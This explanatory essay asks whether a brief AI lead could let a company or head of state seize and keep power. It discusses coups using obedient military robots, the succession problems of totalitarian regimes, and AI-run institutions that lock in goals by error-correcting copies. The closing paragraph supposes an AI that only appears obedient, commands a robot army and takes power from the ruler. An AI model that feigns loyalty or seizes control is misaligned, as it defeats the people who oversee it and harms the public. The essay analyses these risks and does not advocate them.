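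Suppose a country gets a new AI model four months before the rest of the world, and one of its government departments needs 18 months to approve the model, connect it to the department's records and train staff. Even if the department starts on the first day, everyone else will have had similar AI for 14 months by the time the department uses the model, so the country's lead will have made no difference to the department's work.

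Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Politics is open-ended. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at programming and mathematics, where a computer can automatically mark the AI's practice attempts. A company could therefore have the world's best hacking model and still get mediocre advice on how to win a general's support.

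This argument is strong against any plan that requires the leader to reorganise a large institution first, but weaker against a group that only has to use its own computers. A developer's staff can put a new model to work within days, and an AI agent can break into a network whether or not the target has adopted AI. Targets that are slow to change are also slow to strengthen their defences, which helps the attacker.

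#### A state that already has an army

Slow adoption also offers less protection against a head of state, who needs obedient military machines more than a lead in AI. Davidson explains in the AXRP interview that opponents with equally good AI couldn't install it on the army's robots, because the government controls those robots. If 10% of them obeyed the president and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough to seize power.

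Armies buy equipment slowly, so automating a tenth of an army might take ten years. That delay would give a legislature or court time to demand that the machines obey the law. But once the machines were in place, the president's control of them would not end when the public got similar AI, as a company's lead would.

The delay protects people best where leaders have to leave office. An American president can be elected only twice and would have to hand a half-finished project to a successor who might be an opponent, while a ruler without term limits can wait. In the interview, Davidson considers China and Russia at especially high risk because their leaders have already removed most of the checks that a president elsewhere would have to overcome.

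### What could keep a ruler in power

Every ruler so far has aged, and most have depended on people who might change their minds. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), and in an earlier summary on Econlib (2005), that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life. To last, such a regime has to choose successors who believe in it as firmly as its founders did. But while freer countries exist, it also has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. The Soviet Union loosened its control after Stalin died, and China did the same after Mao died.

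If each new ruler had a 20% chance of loosening the regime, and rulers lasted 25 years each, the regime would have a 41% chance of surviving four successions, or a century, and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Caplan worries most about technology that solves the problem of succession, because removing the need for successions would remove this risk to the regime.

Advanced AI might make a temporary lead permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by sufficiently advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. A human organisation's goals drift as its members age, argue and retire, but a computer can store an AI's goals exactly, keep copies in several places and repair any copy that no longer matches the others. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption every year and the majority always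 corrected the rest, three copies would have about a 26% chance of losing the original goals within 1,000 years, and five copies about a 1% chance. These AIs could also do the work of the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel.

Finnveden and colleagues make this conditional on the institution having enough power to defend itself against every outside threat, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. A group that has just used a four-month lead to take over one country would have far less power than that. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then get rid of outside competition, internal resistance and social change. It regards both steps as hard.

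Even people who take lock-in seriously admit that the argument for it is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists it among the weakest parts of a longer case for the importance of this century, and calls that case's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* is more confident that many new ways of making decisions permanent would arrive soon after AI began to improve itself rapidly, and puts the chance of that process starting within ten years at more than one in three. One reader asked what would happen if several institutions built to preserve their goals came into conflict. A government could copy its goals perfectly and still lose a war.

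### What could still end it

Foreign rivals are the most obvious threat, so the spread of AI matters even if it comes too late to prevent a takeover. If other countries get similar AI within a few months, the new regime can't count on staying ahead of them, and they can shelter its opponents or restrict its trade. Caplan sees movement towards a world government as the great political danger because it would leave no rivals. But a regime can survive despite having rivals. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through three generations, next to a much richer and freer South Korea. It solved the problem of succession by keeping power in the family, and it didn't need AI or a technological lead to stay in power.

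AI could also weaken Caplan's dilemma. A regime whose AI does its research doesn't have to educate a large class of engineers or send them abroad, so it can keep up with its rivals while exposing fewer people to foreign ideas.

The rulers may also turn on one another. Forethought illustrates this with a group of 100 people who have equal shares of the economy. If any majority can outgrow the rest, 51 of them can combine against the other 49. But 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to oppose the first step. A shared ideology or binding agreements might hold the group together, and a single ruler with loyal machines might not need a group. Before that point, though, other people probably helped to train the models, run the data centres or command the troops, and any of them could try to keep a copy of the passwords.

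A ruler who replaces human successors with AI has to decide in advance what the AI should do after the ruler dies. If nobody can change its instructions, the AI may go on following them in conditions the ruler never imagined. Giving someone the power to change them brings back the succession problem, because people will fight over who holds that power.

The ruler could also be wrong about the AI's loyalty. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that a president who put an AI that only seemed obedient in charge of a robot army could seize power in a coup and then lose it to the AI. The public would be no closer to getting its power back.
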